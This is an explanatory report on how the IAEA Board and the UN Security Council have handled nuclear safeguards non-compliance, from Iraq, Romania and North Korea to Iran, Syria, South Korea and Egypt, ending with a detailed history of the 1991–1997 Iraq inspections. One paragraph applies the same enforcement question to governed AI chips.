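# Responses to IAEA Non-Compliance Findings, from Iraq to North Korea, Iran and Syria

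## Nuclear safeguards and what is supposed to follow a violation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that checks whether countries keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Governments set it up in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and prevent its military use. When inspectors find evidence that a country has broken its obligations, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can formally declare the country in non-compliance. The Board has made seven such findings, against six countries, but it has little power to penalize countries itself. The consequences have come mostly from the UN Security Council and individual governments, whose responses have ranged from no action to sanctions and war.

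### What countries promise and what inspectors check

Nearly all of this rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their arsenals but agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection. In return, it keeps what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

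The difficulty with the bargain is that centrifuges that enrich uranium to the few per cent most power reactors need can, with more work, enrich it to the 90 per cent or so that counts as weapons-grade. Reactors also produce plutonium in their fuel, which a chemical plant can separate out. A country can therefore get a long way towards a bomb without breaking the treaty, and outsiders have to judge what it is doing from its nuclear material records and its willingness to admit inspectors.

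The IAEA makes that judgement through safeguards, which consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and reports any changes. Inspectors visit the declared facilities, check the operator's records against their own measurements, take samples, and install seals and cameras. In Vienna, analysts compare the declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and any intelligence other governments provide.

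A discrepancy in a state's nuclear material accounts matters more the closer it comes to the amount needed for a bomb. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study by a former head of IAEA safeguards for the UN's disarmament research institute, puts the threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors call this amount a significant quantity. Discrepancies of that size, refusals to let inspectors in, and traces of uranium where the state has declared none are all reported to the Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff. The state first gets a chance to explain.

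How much inspectors may look at depends on the type of agreement:

- Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on their territory or under their control. Every finding of non-compliance so far concerns one of these.
- The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they open civilian facilities of their own choosing.
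- India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, limited to particular facilities and materials.

States with a comprehensive agreement can add an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the IAEA developed in the 1990s. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and covers research that involves no nuclear material. It addresses a weakness of the older system, in which inspectors spent most of their time at places the state had told them about.

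Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that neither the NPT nor the standard comprehensive agreement limits "diversion", which inspectors look for, to the removal of declared material from a declared plant. Carlson takes it to mean any use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the state has declared the material. This scope matters because a state that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to build it at a declared plant. On the narrower reading, a government could escape the ban on weapons by not declaring its uranium.

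### Who decides and who can punish

The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, inspect and report. The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance and whether to report the country to the Security Council, a step that journalists and diplomats often call a referral. The Board's members are governments, so the decision is political as well as technical. The Board rules only on the safeguards agreement and leaves it to the NPT's members and the Council to judge whether a country has broken the treaty itself.

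Article XII of the IAEA's founding Statute sets out what the Board can do on its own authority. The Board can call on the state to correct the breach immediately. If the state fails to do so within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment the state received through the IAEA. A separate article allows the IAEA to suspend a state's membership rights and privileges.

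These penalties take away benefits of IAEA membership, so they have the most effect on a country that values its membership and relies on the agency's help. A country running a secret enrichment plant probably does neither. The Board has also been reluctant to use the penalties. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, explains that a penalized country may retaliate by leaving the IAEA, and perhaps the NPT and its safeguards agreement too, and inspectors would then lose what access they had. Inspectors also cannot stop a violation in progress, because they have neither the legal authority nor the means to prevent anyone from moving nuclear material.

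Only the UN Security Council can take stronger measures. Once it determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to issue demands that bind every UN member, including the accused state, impose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, authorise military force. The UN General Assembly also receives the Board's reports, but its resolutions are not binding.

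A report from the Board does not oblige the Council to act. Findlay lists the Council's options in rising order of severity. It can ignore the case or issue a presidential statement, which is a non-binding summary of its members' shared view. It can pass a resolution telling the country to cooperate, with or without invoking Chapter VII, then add sanctions, tighten them, and finally turn to military force. Each resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from the five permanent members, which are the same five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

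No member of the IAEA Board has a veto, so a country's allies can be outvoted there and still protect it if they hold a veto in the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Associated Press dispatch *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) judged new UN penalties unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reached the same conclusion, noting that Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement denying that the Board's decision had any legal basis.

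If the Security Council stalls, governments can still act without it. They can impose their own sanctions, offer fuel or reactors in exchange for restraint, or bomb nuclear sites. Some of the most consequential responses to the findings were taken this way, and the IAEA ended up monitoring deals it had not negotiated.

### The findings to date

The table's dates up to 2011 come from UNIDIR and Findlay. The date of the second Iranian finding comes from The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and the date of the report that followed it comes from Liechtenstein.

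| Country | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council | First Council resolution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 18 July 1991 | July 1991 | August 1991 |
| Romania | 17 June 1992 | July 1992, for information only | None |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | April 1993 | May 1993 |
| Libya | March 2004 | March 2004, for information only | None (presidential statement, April 2004) |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | July 2006 |
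| Syria | 9 June 2011 | June 2011 | None |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | Unlikely, with Russia and China opposed |

The Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes in April 1991, three months before the Board made its finding. The Board's finding on Romania was a statement by its chair, with no resolution or vote. Romania's new government had itself told the IAEA that its predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. "For information only" marks cases in which the Board considered that the country was already correcting the problem and sought no action from the Council.

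Sources date Iran's first case to 2005 or 2006, depending on whether they go by the Board's finding of non-compliance or its report. Carlson, for example, lists it under 2006. The Board usually makes the finding and reports it at the same meeting, but with Iran it adopted the finding in September 2005, put off deciding on the report's timing and content, and voted in February 2006 to send it.

The Board did the same two decades later, with a much longer gap of almost fifteen months. This has also caused some confusion. The Arms Control Association dates the second finding to June 2026, but in that month's resolution the Board demanded information and access. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) reported that the Board regretted Iran's failure over the previous twelve months to remedy the non-compliance already on record.

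Sources also differ on how many countries have been in non-compliance. Findlay and Carlson count six. UNIDIR's main tally includes only the four whose cases went to the Security Council for action, and it lists Romania and Libya separately. The Secretariat has also brought breaches by two other countries, South Korea and Egypt, to the Board, which expressed concern about both but reported neither to the Council.

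### Iklé's question

In 1961, seven years before the NPT existed, the American strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem that runs through all of these cases. Governments were then preoccupied with how to detect cheating on any arms agreements they might reach. Iklé replied in the opening of *After Detection—What?* that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

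The reasoning appears in a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, from the year before: Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. The risk of detection does not by itself deter a government. What deters it is the fear that the consequences of detection will outweigh the gains from cheating. A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose that cheating is worth *G* to a government, that the chance of detection is *p*, and that the response to detection would cost it *C*. If the government keeps its gains even after detection, cheating pays whenever

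*G* > *p* × *C*.

Better inspection raises *p*, but the right-hand side stays close to zero if *C* is close to zero. Early detection can also shrink *G*, but only if other countries use the extra time to step in before the bomb is finished.

Iklé went on to ask what *C* might consist of. The study considers the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps by that country to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement, and measures that go further. The list fits the nuclear cases a little awkwardly because it assumes an injured country with its own forces and a strong reason to respond. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, all the treaty's members share the injury, and the formal response has to come from the Security Council, whose permanent members may each have other dealings with the violator. These differences,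 if anything, make Iklé's worry more serious.

The record is an imperfect test of the argument, however, because *p* was often low too. According to UNIDIR, standard inspection procedures uncovered the breach in only two of the eight cases that reached the Board by 2011, North Korea and Egypt. Romania, South Korea and Libya reported themselves. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, the first indications came from outside the IAEA. UNIDIR concludes that in some cases governments considered the risk of detection too low to deter them. A government that expects to avoid detection has no need to consider how the Security Council would respond.

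Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, also defend detection on grounds other than deterrence. They argue that critics who cite North Korea's bomb as proof of the treaty's failure overlook what inspection achieved there. It exposed the violation and gave other countries a legitimate basis for a joint response, even though it could not keep North Korea in the treaty or stop it from building weapons. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it does not answer Iklé's question, because the value of that legitimate basis depends on how governments respond.

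The question of what should follow a violation now arises for governed AI chips, which have built-in features that enforce or report limits on where the chips are or how people use them. If inspectors found that someone had altered or defeated those features, somebody would have to decide how to respond, with no comparable history of chip inspections as a guide. The nuclear record is the natural place to look because, by Findlay's reckoning, the IAEA had more experience of handling non-compliance by 2015 than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

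## How a suspected breach becomes a formal finding

Before governments can respond to a violation, the IAEA has to establish that one took place. The Statute covers this in part of a single paragraph, Article XII.C. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who must pass the report on to the Board. The Board "shall call upon" the state to remedy the violation and "shall report the non-compliance" to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Read literally, the paragraph requires any breach an inspector finds to be reported to the UN, and neither the Director General nor the Board may stop the report.

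In practice, people can stop the process at every stage. Findlay reviewed the eight cases the Secretariat had brought to the Board by 2015 (the six countries in the table above, plus South Korea and Egypt) and concluded that none had followed the steps set out in the Statute. The Secretariat and the Board had worked out the procedure as they went along.

### From an anomaly to a vote

Most irregularities in a country's nuclear accounts are trivial, and the IAEA has terms for sorting them. A discrepancy is a mismatch between a plant's records, the state's reports and what inspectors observe. It becomes an anomaly if it involves a significant quantity of material. An anomaly can also be a refusal to give an inspector access, a missing IAEA seal or a camera that someone has tampered with. Neither label is an accusation of non-compliance.

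An inspector who notices a problem first raises it on the spot, with the plant's operator or a government official. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the safeguards department in Vienna asks the state for an explanation, more information or another visit. The head of the department, a Deputy Director General, decides whether to take the matter to the Director General. Thresholds for the amount of nuclear material involved are only a guide to this decision. In North Korea, the first gap inspectors noticed was 60 grams, below the 100-gram threshold for a discrepancy. According to Findlay, staff told the Director General anyway, after considerable debate.

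The Director General can then try to settle the case quietly, by calling in the state's ambassador, writing to a minister or flying to the capital. This avoids embarrassing the state if the breach turns out to be innocent, or the IAEA if its staff have made a mistake. It can also give a guilty state time to hide evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, made that complaint about the IAEA under Mohamed ElBaradei, its Director General until 2009.

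If talks fail, the Director General reports to the Board, orally or in writing, and safeguards staff brief the members on the technical detail. The accused state can reply. It may even have a seat on the Board, as Iraq did in 1991. Members prefer to decide by consensus and vote only when they cannot reach one. On Findlay's account, practice has given them four options:

- make no finding, usually while demanding that the state explain itself and cooperate;
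- make a finding but hold back the report to the Security Council while diplomacy continues;
- make a finding and report it "for information purposes only";
- make a finding and report it straight away, expecting the Council to act.

The Board invented the third option for Romania, and it appears in no legal text. No set procedure exists for closing a case either, and the IAEA has simply listed some states as compliant again in its annual safeguards report.

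### What the rules leave open

The Board has interpreted the comprehensive safeguards agreements as allowing these options. The agreements all follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, which has two paragraphs that deal with suspected breaches in softer terms than the Statute does.

| Provision | When it applies | What the Board does |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article XII.C | The Board finds non-compliance | It "shall" call on the state to remedy the breach and "shall" report it |
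| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 18 | The Board decides that some step by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification | It "may" call on the state to take that step without delay |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | The IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" | It "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C, after giving the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it |

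Under paragraph 19, inspectors need only show that they cannot verify that a state has put no uranium into a bomb, which is easier than proving that it has a weapons programme. Carlson, drawing on a history of the negotiations, explains that the drafters thought the IAEA was unlikely ever to prove diversion. A state can therefore be found in non-compliance solely for keeping inspectors out.

The word "non-compliance" does not appear in INFCIRC/153, and IAEA members have never agreed on a definition. The IAEA glossary defines it as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement", which is circular. This definition also covers late reports and clerical errors, so it leaves open how serious a breach has to be. Carlson would limit the term to a material breach, meaning the violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose. In 2004 Australia proposed limiting it to breaches with possible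 implications for international peace and security, since those are the Security Council's responsibility. Findlay objects that the Council should judge whether a breach has such implications, and that the Board would find this hard to predict. For example, North Korea and South Korea both failed to declare fairly small amounts of nuclear material, but only North Korea turned out to be building a bomb.

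Findlay reports that Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, considers a precise definition of non-compliance risky. If a dangerous case fell outside it, a majority of the Board could decline to report the state.

### The word "non-compliance" and the duty to report

In the first three cases (Iraq, Romania and North Korea), the Director General used the word "non-compliance" without controversy, because Board members broadly agreed that a breach had occurred and that the UN Security Council should know. They disagreed over Iran. In 2003 the United States pressed for the word because it expected a report to the Council to follow, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet.

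ElBaradei asked the IAEA's lawyers whether he had to use the term "non-compliance". Findlay (2016) recounts in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that they advised that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. ElBaradei's November 2003 report accordingly accused Iran of "breaches of its obligation to comply". The Secretariat later avoided the term in the cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria as well, and left the finding to the Board.

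The Secretariat has a practical reason to avoid the term "non-compliance", since the inspectors' credibility would suffer if they announced it and the Board then disagreed. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, nevertheless called the choice of words "a distinction without a difference" in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) and described how Iran had exploited it. Iran argued that the Board had no legal basis for going to the Security Council, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". The Secretariat's caution made this argument possible, though the argument was weak because the Board had already reported Libya on the basis of a document that did not contain the word.

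The lawyers also advised in 2003 that the Board has discretion over whether to report a finding to the Council, although the Statute uses the word "shall". Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the IAEA, defends this view on the ground that a state's obligations come from its safeguards agreement, which uses the word "may". Some states with such agreements do not belong to the IAEA, so the Statute cannot be the basis for reporting them.

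Ford (2009), in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, takes the opposite view, arguing that "shall" is mandatory and that the Board broke the IAEA's Statute by waiting years to report Iran. Carlson objects more narrowly, arguing from the negotiating history that the drafters wrote "may" to let the Board act on strong suspicion without proof, not to let it withhold a finding.

Carlson's reading fits the purpose of paragraph 19 better than the lawyers' does. But the disagreement matters less than it seems, because the Board eventually reported all seven of its findings, though it delayed reporting both of those on Iran. It has instead treated making a finding as optional. Article XII.C obliges the Board to report only non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and Goldschmidt accepts that it need not make a finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. Members who want to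 spare a state can therefore decline to make a finding, as they did with South Korea and Egypt.

### Three mild cases

In April 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, at its nuclear research institute in Pitești. During a reorganisation, staff there had found plutonium that the institute had secretly separated from research reactor fuel under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader overthrown in 1989. There were about 100 milligrams, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. According to Findlay, Romania had persuaded the IAEA to exempt a small amount of spent fuel from safeguards, then used it for the separation experiments.

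Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board in June that inspectors had confirmed the government's account. He added that safeguards were not designed to detect such small amounts, but that states still had to keep to their agreements. The Board thanked the new government and reported the case to the UN Security Council for information. The finding did Romania no harm, since the blame fell on a regime that no longer existed. ElBaradei later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further.

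South Korea also reported itself. In August 2004, while submitting its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned that researchers had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a reactor in the early 1980s and studied how to separate the plutonium, and that others had tested a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981. The government said it had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them.

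South Korea had given reasons for doubt by refusing to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999 and turning down IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern". In November the Board's chair agreed, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The Board passed no resolution. In its report for 2007 the IAEA concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

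Egypt came to the Board's attention because safeguards staff read scientific papers describing work that Egypt had never declared. According to Goldschmidt, the material included 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in preparing uranium for enrichment or making uranium metal), 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories.

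Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations, particularly for small quantities of nuclear material used in research. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, attributed the lapses to sloppiness and poor oversight, but still reported "repeated failures" to the Board in February 2005. The Board again responded only with a summary by the chair.

Of Romania, South Korea and Egypt, only Romania received a finding of non-compliance, probably because the meaning of a finding had changed by the time the Board considered the other two. In 1992 the term was uncontroversial. By late 2004 the Board was fighting over whether to use it against Iran, and South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against being grouped with Iran. South Korea was also taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, where a finding would have been awkward. Goldschmidt thinks the Board then followed the South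 Korean precedent with Egypt. The amounts of material do not explain the difference, because Romania had the least. Neither does self-reporting, which South Korea also did, nor cooperation, since all three states cooperated in the end.

Leniency also had a technical basis. Even Goldschmidt saw no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment in either country. But the Board had not regarded Iran's undeclared materials as trivial, even though some of the quantities were also modest. Iran had used about 30 kilograms of uranium metal, roughly ten times the Egyptian amount, and about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, roughly six times the Egyptian amount.

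### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

Goldschmidt concluded that the South Korean and Egyptian cases had set "unfortunate precedents". He proposed that the Board treat any special report from the Director General on a particular country as a report of non-compliance unless the text expressly states otherwise. He also wanted the Board to find both countries in non-compliance retroactively and report this to the Security Council for information only. The Libyan case showed that such a report need not lead to penalties.

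The more ambitious proposal concerns what follows a finding. Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, asked the Security Council to adopt a generic resolution under Chapter VII, naming no country, that would take effect whenever the IAEA found a state in non-compliance. It would have three consequences:

1. Inspectors would gain immediate access to all places, data and people until they had established that the state's declarations were complete.
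2. The state would have sixty days to accept an additional safeguards agreement that would survive its withdrawal from the NPT.
3. The state would lose the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for ten years, a period the Council could extend.

Goldschmidt's *Safeguards Noncompliance* sets out a later version that works in stages and applies only to states that do not cooperate adequately. At the IAEA's request, the Council would first order wider access. If the Director General could not confirm within sixty days that the state was complying in full, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If the state still did not comply, the Council would call on all countries to end military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt argues that governments would find it easier to agree on such measures before they know whose ally will be affected.

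Findlay thinks that the process cannot run automatically, because the hard cases involve ambiguous evidence and governments will always weigh the consequences. On this view, the default rule would change little, because a Director General who wanted to spare a country could add the sentence saying that the report was not one of non-compliance. Findlay also says that reopening the two old cases "smacks of double jeopardy". But Findlay wants the Board to report every case of non-compliance to the Council, at least for information, so the two are closer on minor breaches than they first appear. They disagree mainly about how much should follow automatically.

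The cases of Romania and South Korea are arguments against the 2006 resolution. It would have taken away Romania's right to enrich or reprocess for ten years because of 100 milligrams of plutonium that its own government had reported. The next government to discover a predecessor's secret would have had good reason to keep quiet, and South Korea's friends on the Board would have had even more reason to avoid a finding. Findlay's flexible approach worked better here, since South Korea cooperated without a penalty and the IAEA cleared it within a few years.

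Egypt is a harder case for Findlay. ElBaradei never sent the Board a second report on it. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas research centre. When Egypt's ambassador protested that the IAEA had disclosed this, ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier problems, and Egypt backed down within days. In its report for 2008, the IAEA declared the original issues no longer outstanding, but it had not identified the source of the particles. Egypt had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors could not conclude that its declarations were complete. A formal finding might not have forced Egypt to accept a Protocol, but it would have made the case harder to drop.

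The staged resolution would have suited all three countries better. It would have left Romania and South Korea alone, and the IAEA could have used it to seek wider access in Egypt. But the Council would have to pass a new resolution at each stage, and a permanent member could veto any of them, regardless of any earlier promise. Under a version in Goldschmidt's 2009 article, a non-compliant state must suspend its sensitive work if it fails to cooperate "fully and proactively". No further vote would be needed, but somebody would still have to decide whether the state was cooperating, and the Board's members already disagree about that.

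## Disarmament imposed by inspection: Iraq, 1991 to 1997

In Iraq the Security Council went further than in any other case, and it acted before the IAEA's Board had found anything wrong. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. The ceasefire terms, which the Council adopted on 3 April, obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council had little evidence about the nuclear programme beyond "reports in the hands of Member States". Inspectors spent the next six years finding out what Iraq had and eliminating it, while Iraqi officials hid as much as they could.

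### The ceasefire terms

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* passed by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. It was a binding Chapter VII resolution, and the formal ceasefire took effect only once Iraq had accepted it. On nuclear matters Iraq had to:

- promise not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material or the means of making either;
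- declare within fifteen days where all such items were, and how much of each it had;
- hand over its weapons-usable material to the IAEA for removal;
- accept immediate inspections, and let inspectors destroy, remove or "render harmless" everything else on the list;
- accept monitoring afterwards, for which the resolution set no end date.

The IAEA's Director General had 45 days to draw up a disarmament plan and another 45 to carry it out once the Council approved it. The ban on Iraqi exports, mostly oil, would end once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had met all its disarmament duties, including those on chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

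The Council passed two more resolutions that year as Iraq obstructed the inspectors. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes Resolution 707, of 15 August, as a reaction to Iraq's repeated failures to disclose its weapons facilities and admit inspectors. The resolution demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure and immediate, unconditional access to any site, record or vehicle. It also ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Resolution 715, of 11 October, approved the plans for long-term monitoring. It also called for a system to track future sales of sensitive goods to Iraq, and for progress reports at least every six months. Iraq rejected the resolution and did not accept it until November 1993.

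### Two inspecting bodies

The Council gave the nuclear work to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, rather than to the agency as an institution. Findlay explains that this was meant to keep the Board out of the case, because Iraq had a seat on it and the United States feared that Iraq's supporters there would interfere. Blix set up the Iraq Action Team, a unit outside the safeguards department that reported directly to him.

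A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the dismantling of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. It reported to the Security Council and dealt only with Iraq. UNSCOM also provided transport and logistics for the IAEA Action Team and could designate undeclared sites for nuclear inspection.

IAEA inspectors were used to confidentiality and to raising problems with the state first, while UNSCOM reported every problem it met. In August 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium. UNSCOM's deputy head, Robert Gallucci, told the Council without waiting for Blix, apparently because he suspected that Blix would be reluctant to do so, which Blix denies.

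The Action Team soon became more sceptical too. David Kay, who led some of the early inspections, recalled that the report on the first would have said the inspectors had seen everything and the Iraqis had nothing. The IAEA never issued it, because the second inspection proved it wrong.

### The confrontations of 1991

The fullest account of the campaign is the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1997), which Blix sent to the Council that October. It begins with Iraq's declaration of 18 April 1991 that it had no nuclear weapons and none of the materials or facilities covered by the resolution. The IAEA objected the next day. On 27 April Iraq listed the nuclear material it had already declared under safeguards, 23 buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It left out all its main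 enrichment plants and the centre where it was developing a bomb.

Before inspectors arrived in May, Iraqi crews had removed the machines from the enrichment sites. They buried much of the equipment, dug it up again and drove it from place to place. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of inspection reports, the second inspection team traced the equipment to military camps but could not get in. While guards held the inspectors at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

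The UN and the IAEA then sent a high-level delegation to Baghdad, and the UN Secretary-General intervened personally. On 7 July Iraq produced a much longer declaration, in which it admitted enriching uranium, separating plutonium and buying unreported uranium from Brazil. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July. Findlay records that 31 members voted in favour, only Iraq voted against, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. The finding changed little in practice, since the Council had already imposed far more than the Board could have asked for.

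Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. In late September the sixth inspection team, led by Kay, searched for written evidence and found a large store of documents on the programme, which Iraq had code-named Petrochemical Project 3. On 23 September Iraqi officials seized most of the papers and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later admitted that its staff had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove everything that came from the weapons design group. But the inspectors had kept a few papers, and these proved that the purpose of Al Atheer, supposedly a materials research centre, was to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

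The next day the team found more records in another building in Baghdad and refused to give them up. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in the car park for four days, where they slept in their vehicles and spoke to journalists by satellite telephone. Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq let them leave with the documents. In October it admitted that it had done research on weapons and had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

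### What these inspectors could do that others cannot

Ordinary safeguards inspectors could not have seized those papers or gone to those camps. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, stresses that safeguards agreements do not give inspectors "anytime-anywhere" access. An inspector who suspects an undeclared site can request a special inspection, but needs the state's permission to carry it out.

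| | Ordinary safeguards in 1991 | Iraq under the Council's resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Declared facilities; others only by special inspection, with the state's consent | Any site the inspectors or UNSCOM chose, often without notice |
| Documents | Accounting and operating records for declared material | Any record, which inspectors could copy or take away |
| Weapons-usable material | Stays with the state, under inspection | Passes to the IAEA for removal |
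| Equipment and buildings | Inspectors check how the state uses them | Inspectors can destroy or remove them |
| If the state refuses | The Board can report it to the Security Council | The state is already in breach of a binding resolution and the ceasefire terms |

The inspectors also had better information than usual, because governments gave them intelligence, experts and equipment, and Iraq had to answer questions about its suppliers as well as its nuclear material. Iraq still obstructed inspectors at site gates, but they did not have to persuade the Board or the Council that they had a right to be there.

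### What they found and destroyed

The biggest discovery was a programme of electromagnetic isotope separation, a method from the American bomb project of the 1940s. A machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms, which a magnet bends. Atoms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, are slightly lighter than the rest and follow a tighter curve, so they can be collected separately. The method is slow and uses a lot of electricity, but Iraq chose it in the early 1980s because the alternatives were technically harder and required equipment under export controls.

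Iraq planned two identical plants, at Tarmiya and Sharqat, each designed to produce 15 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Together they would have yielded about 28 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. When the war began, only eight of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya were partly working, and Sharqat was still under construction. By the IAEA's figures, the separators at Tuwaitha had produced 640 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 7.2 per cent, and those at Tarmiya 685 grams at 3 per cent. This material contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235 in total.

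Iraq was also working on gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. It had tested a prototype, obtained designs from foreign specialists and bought 100 tonnes of maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy used for the spinning parts. It had considered a hall for up to 1,000 machines, but had made only about 8 kilograms of the gas to feed them. It had also produced about 5 grams of plutonium. Iraq aimed to have its first weapon in 1991, but could not have met that date with material it had enriched itself.

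Inspectors did most of the destruction between late 1991 and November 1992. They blew up buildings totalling more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, including the main ones at Al Atheer, and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tonnes of special alloys. They cut up separation equipment with torches and poured cement into the sealed boxes that chemists had used to handle plutonium. At a foundry in Basra, workers melted about 76 tonnes of maraging steel and mixed it with an equal amount of high-carbon steel, which made it useless for centrifuges.

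The most dangerous material in Iraq was nearly 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the country had declared all along. It was contained in research reactor fuel from Russia and France. The IAEA shipped out the fresh and lightly used fuel in three consignments between November 1991 and June 1992. The spent fuel was far more radioactive and took longer to remove, and the last of it left in February 1994.

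Long-term monitoring became fully operational in August 1994, when the Action Team set up a permanent group in Baghdad. By October 1997 it had made more than 1,000 monitoring visits, most of them unannounced. Inspectors also tested Iraq's rivers and lakes every six months for traces of nuclear work. The tests were sensitive enough to detect isotopes from hospitals, but found no sign of a revived programme.

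### What Hussein Kamel's defection revealed

On 7 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. The government expected him to talk, and within days it invited the IAEA back to Baghdad to hear what it said Kamel had been hiding. It then led inspectors to a farm that held more than 500,000 pages of documents and that it said belonged to Kamel's family.

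The most serious revelation was a crash programme begun in August 1990, just after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and use it in a bomb. By January 1991 it was ready to start the extraction. IAEA inspectors had checked the fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990 and found it in place. The safeguards had worked as designed, but Iraq could have started cutting up the fuel as soon as the inspectors left.

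Iraq also admitted that its centrifuge programme had its headquarters at Rashdiya, a site it had concealed for four years. Follow-up inspections showed that it had made more progress than it had acknowledged on the explosive part of the bomb, on shaping uranium metal and on fitting a warhead to a missile.

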